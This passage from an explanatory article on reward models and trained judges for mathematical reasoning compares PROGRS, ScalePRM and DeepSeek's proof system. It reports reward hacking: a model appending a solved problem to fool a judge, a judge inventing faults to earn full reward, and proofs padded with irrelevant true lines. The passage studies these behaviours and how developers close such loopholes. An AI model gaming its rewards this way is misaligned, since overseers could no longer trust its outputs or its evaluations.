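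The gains were less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with the better of two versions trained on final answers, PROGRS scored between 1.5 and 4.2 points higher on three tests and lower on the other three, including nine points lower on AMC 2023. The scorer also has 7 billion parameters, so marking solutions takes considerable extra computation, which the comparisons by number of attempts don't count. The method doesn't fully prevent reward hacking either. If every attempt at a problem fails, the final answers provide no feedback, and the step scores alone determine which failed attempts the model learns to imitate.

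*ScalePRM* reports that a trained judge can work without known answers. After the researchers restricted the response format to stop a model from appending a solved problem, training on the judge's overall verdict beat training on true final answers on every test. The judge considered the steps in reaching that verdict but did not add up their scores. The restriction closed a loophole the researchers had already found, and longer training might still expose another.

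### Retraining the judge, and formal checks

Developers can keep correcting the scorer instead of leaving it fixed and limiting its influence. DeepSeek did this in its 2025 proof system by training a judge and a solver in turn. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge learned to predict these scores and list each proof's faults. The solver then learned from the judge's scores, and its new proofs provided harder examples for retraining the judge.

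The judge's reward also had a loophole, because the judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to assess whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the judge's reward by this checker's score. The average quality of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although these ratings came from the second checker itself.

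The solver also has to grade its own proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment make up the other 24%. A solver that writes a worthless proof and reports its faults can still earn a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect earns nothing.

For new proofs, the judge writes several independent reports, and the second checker reviews any faults they list. If enough reports give the same low score and the checker confirms their faults, the proof gets that score. If no report lists a real fault, the proof gets full marks. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, though the reports may all miss the same kinds of fault.

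The best evidence against this comes from human experts, who marked the final proofs and found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. A solver that had only learned to get high scores from its judge would not have done so well. But the study did not train a solver against a fixed judge for comparison, so it can't show how much of this success came from retraining the judge.

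Formal verifiers, which Emadi lists as one source of correct step labels, don't rely on a trained judge and aren't swayed by persuasive wording. Lean also rejects the empty answers that exploited the lowest mark, because a proof has to reach the stated theorem.

Even with formal checks, combining marks remains a problem. If a model earned a point for every valid line, it could fill its proof with true but irrelevant statements. Rewarding only complete proofs removes that incentive, but then an almost correct proof earns nothing. Formal checks also limit training to problems that someone has translated into formal language, so a trained judge remains useful for proofs in ordinary prose.
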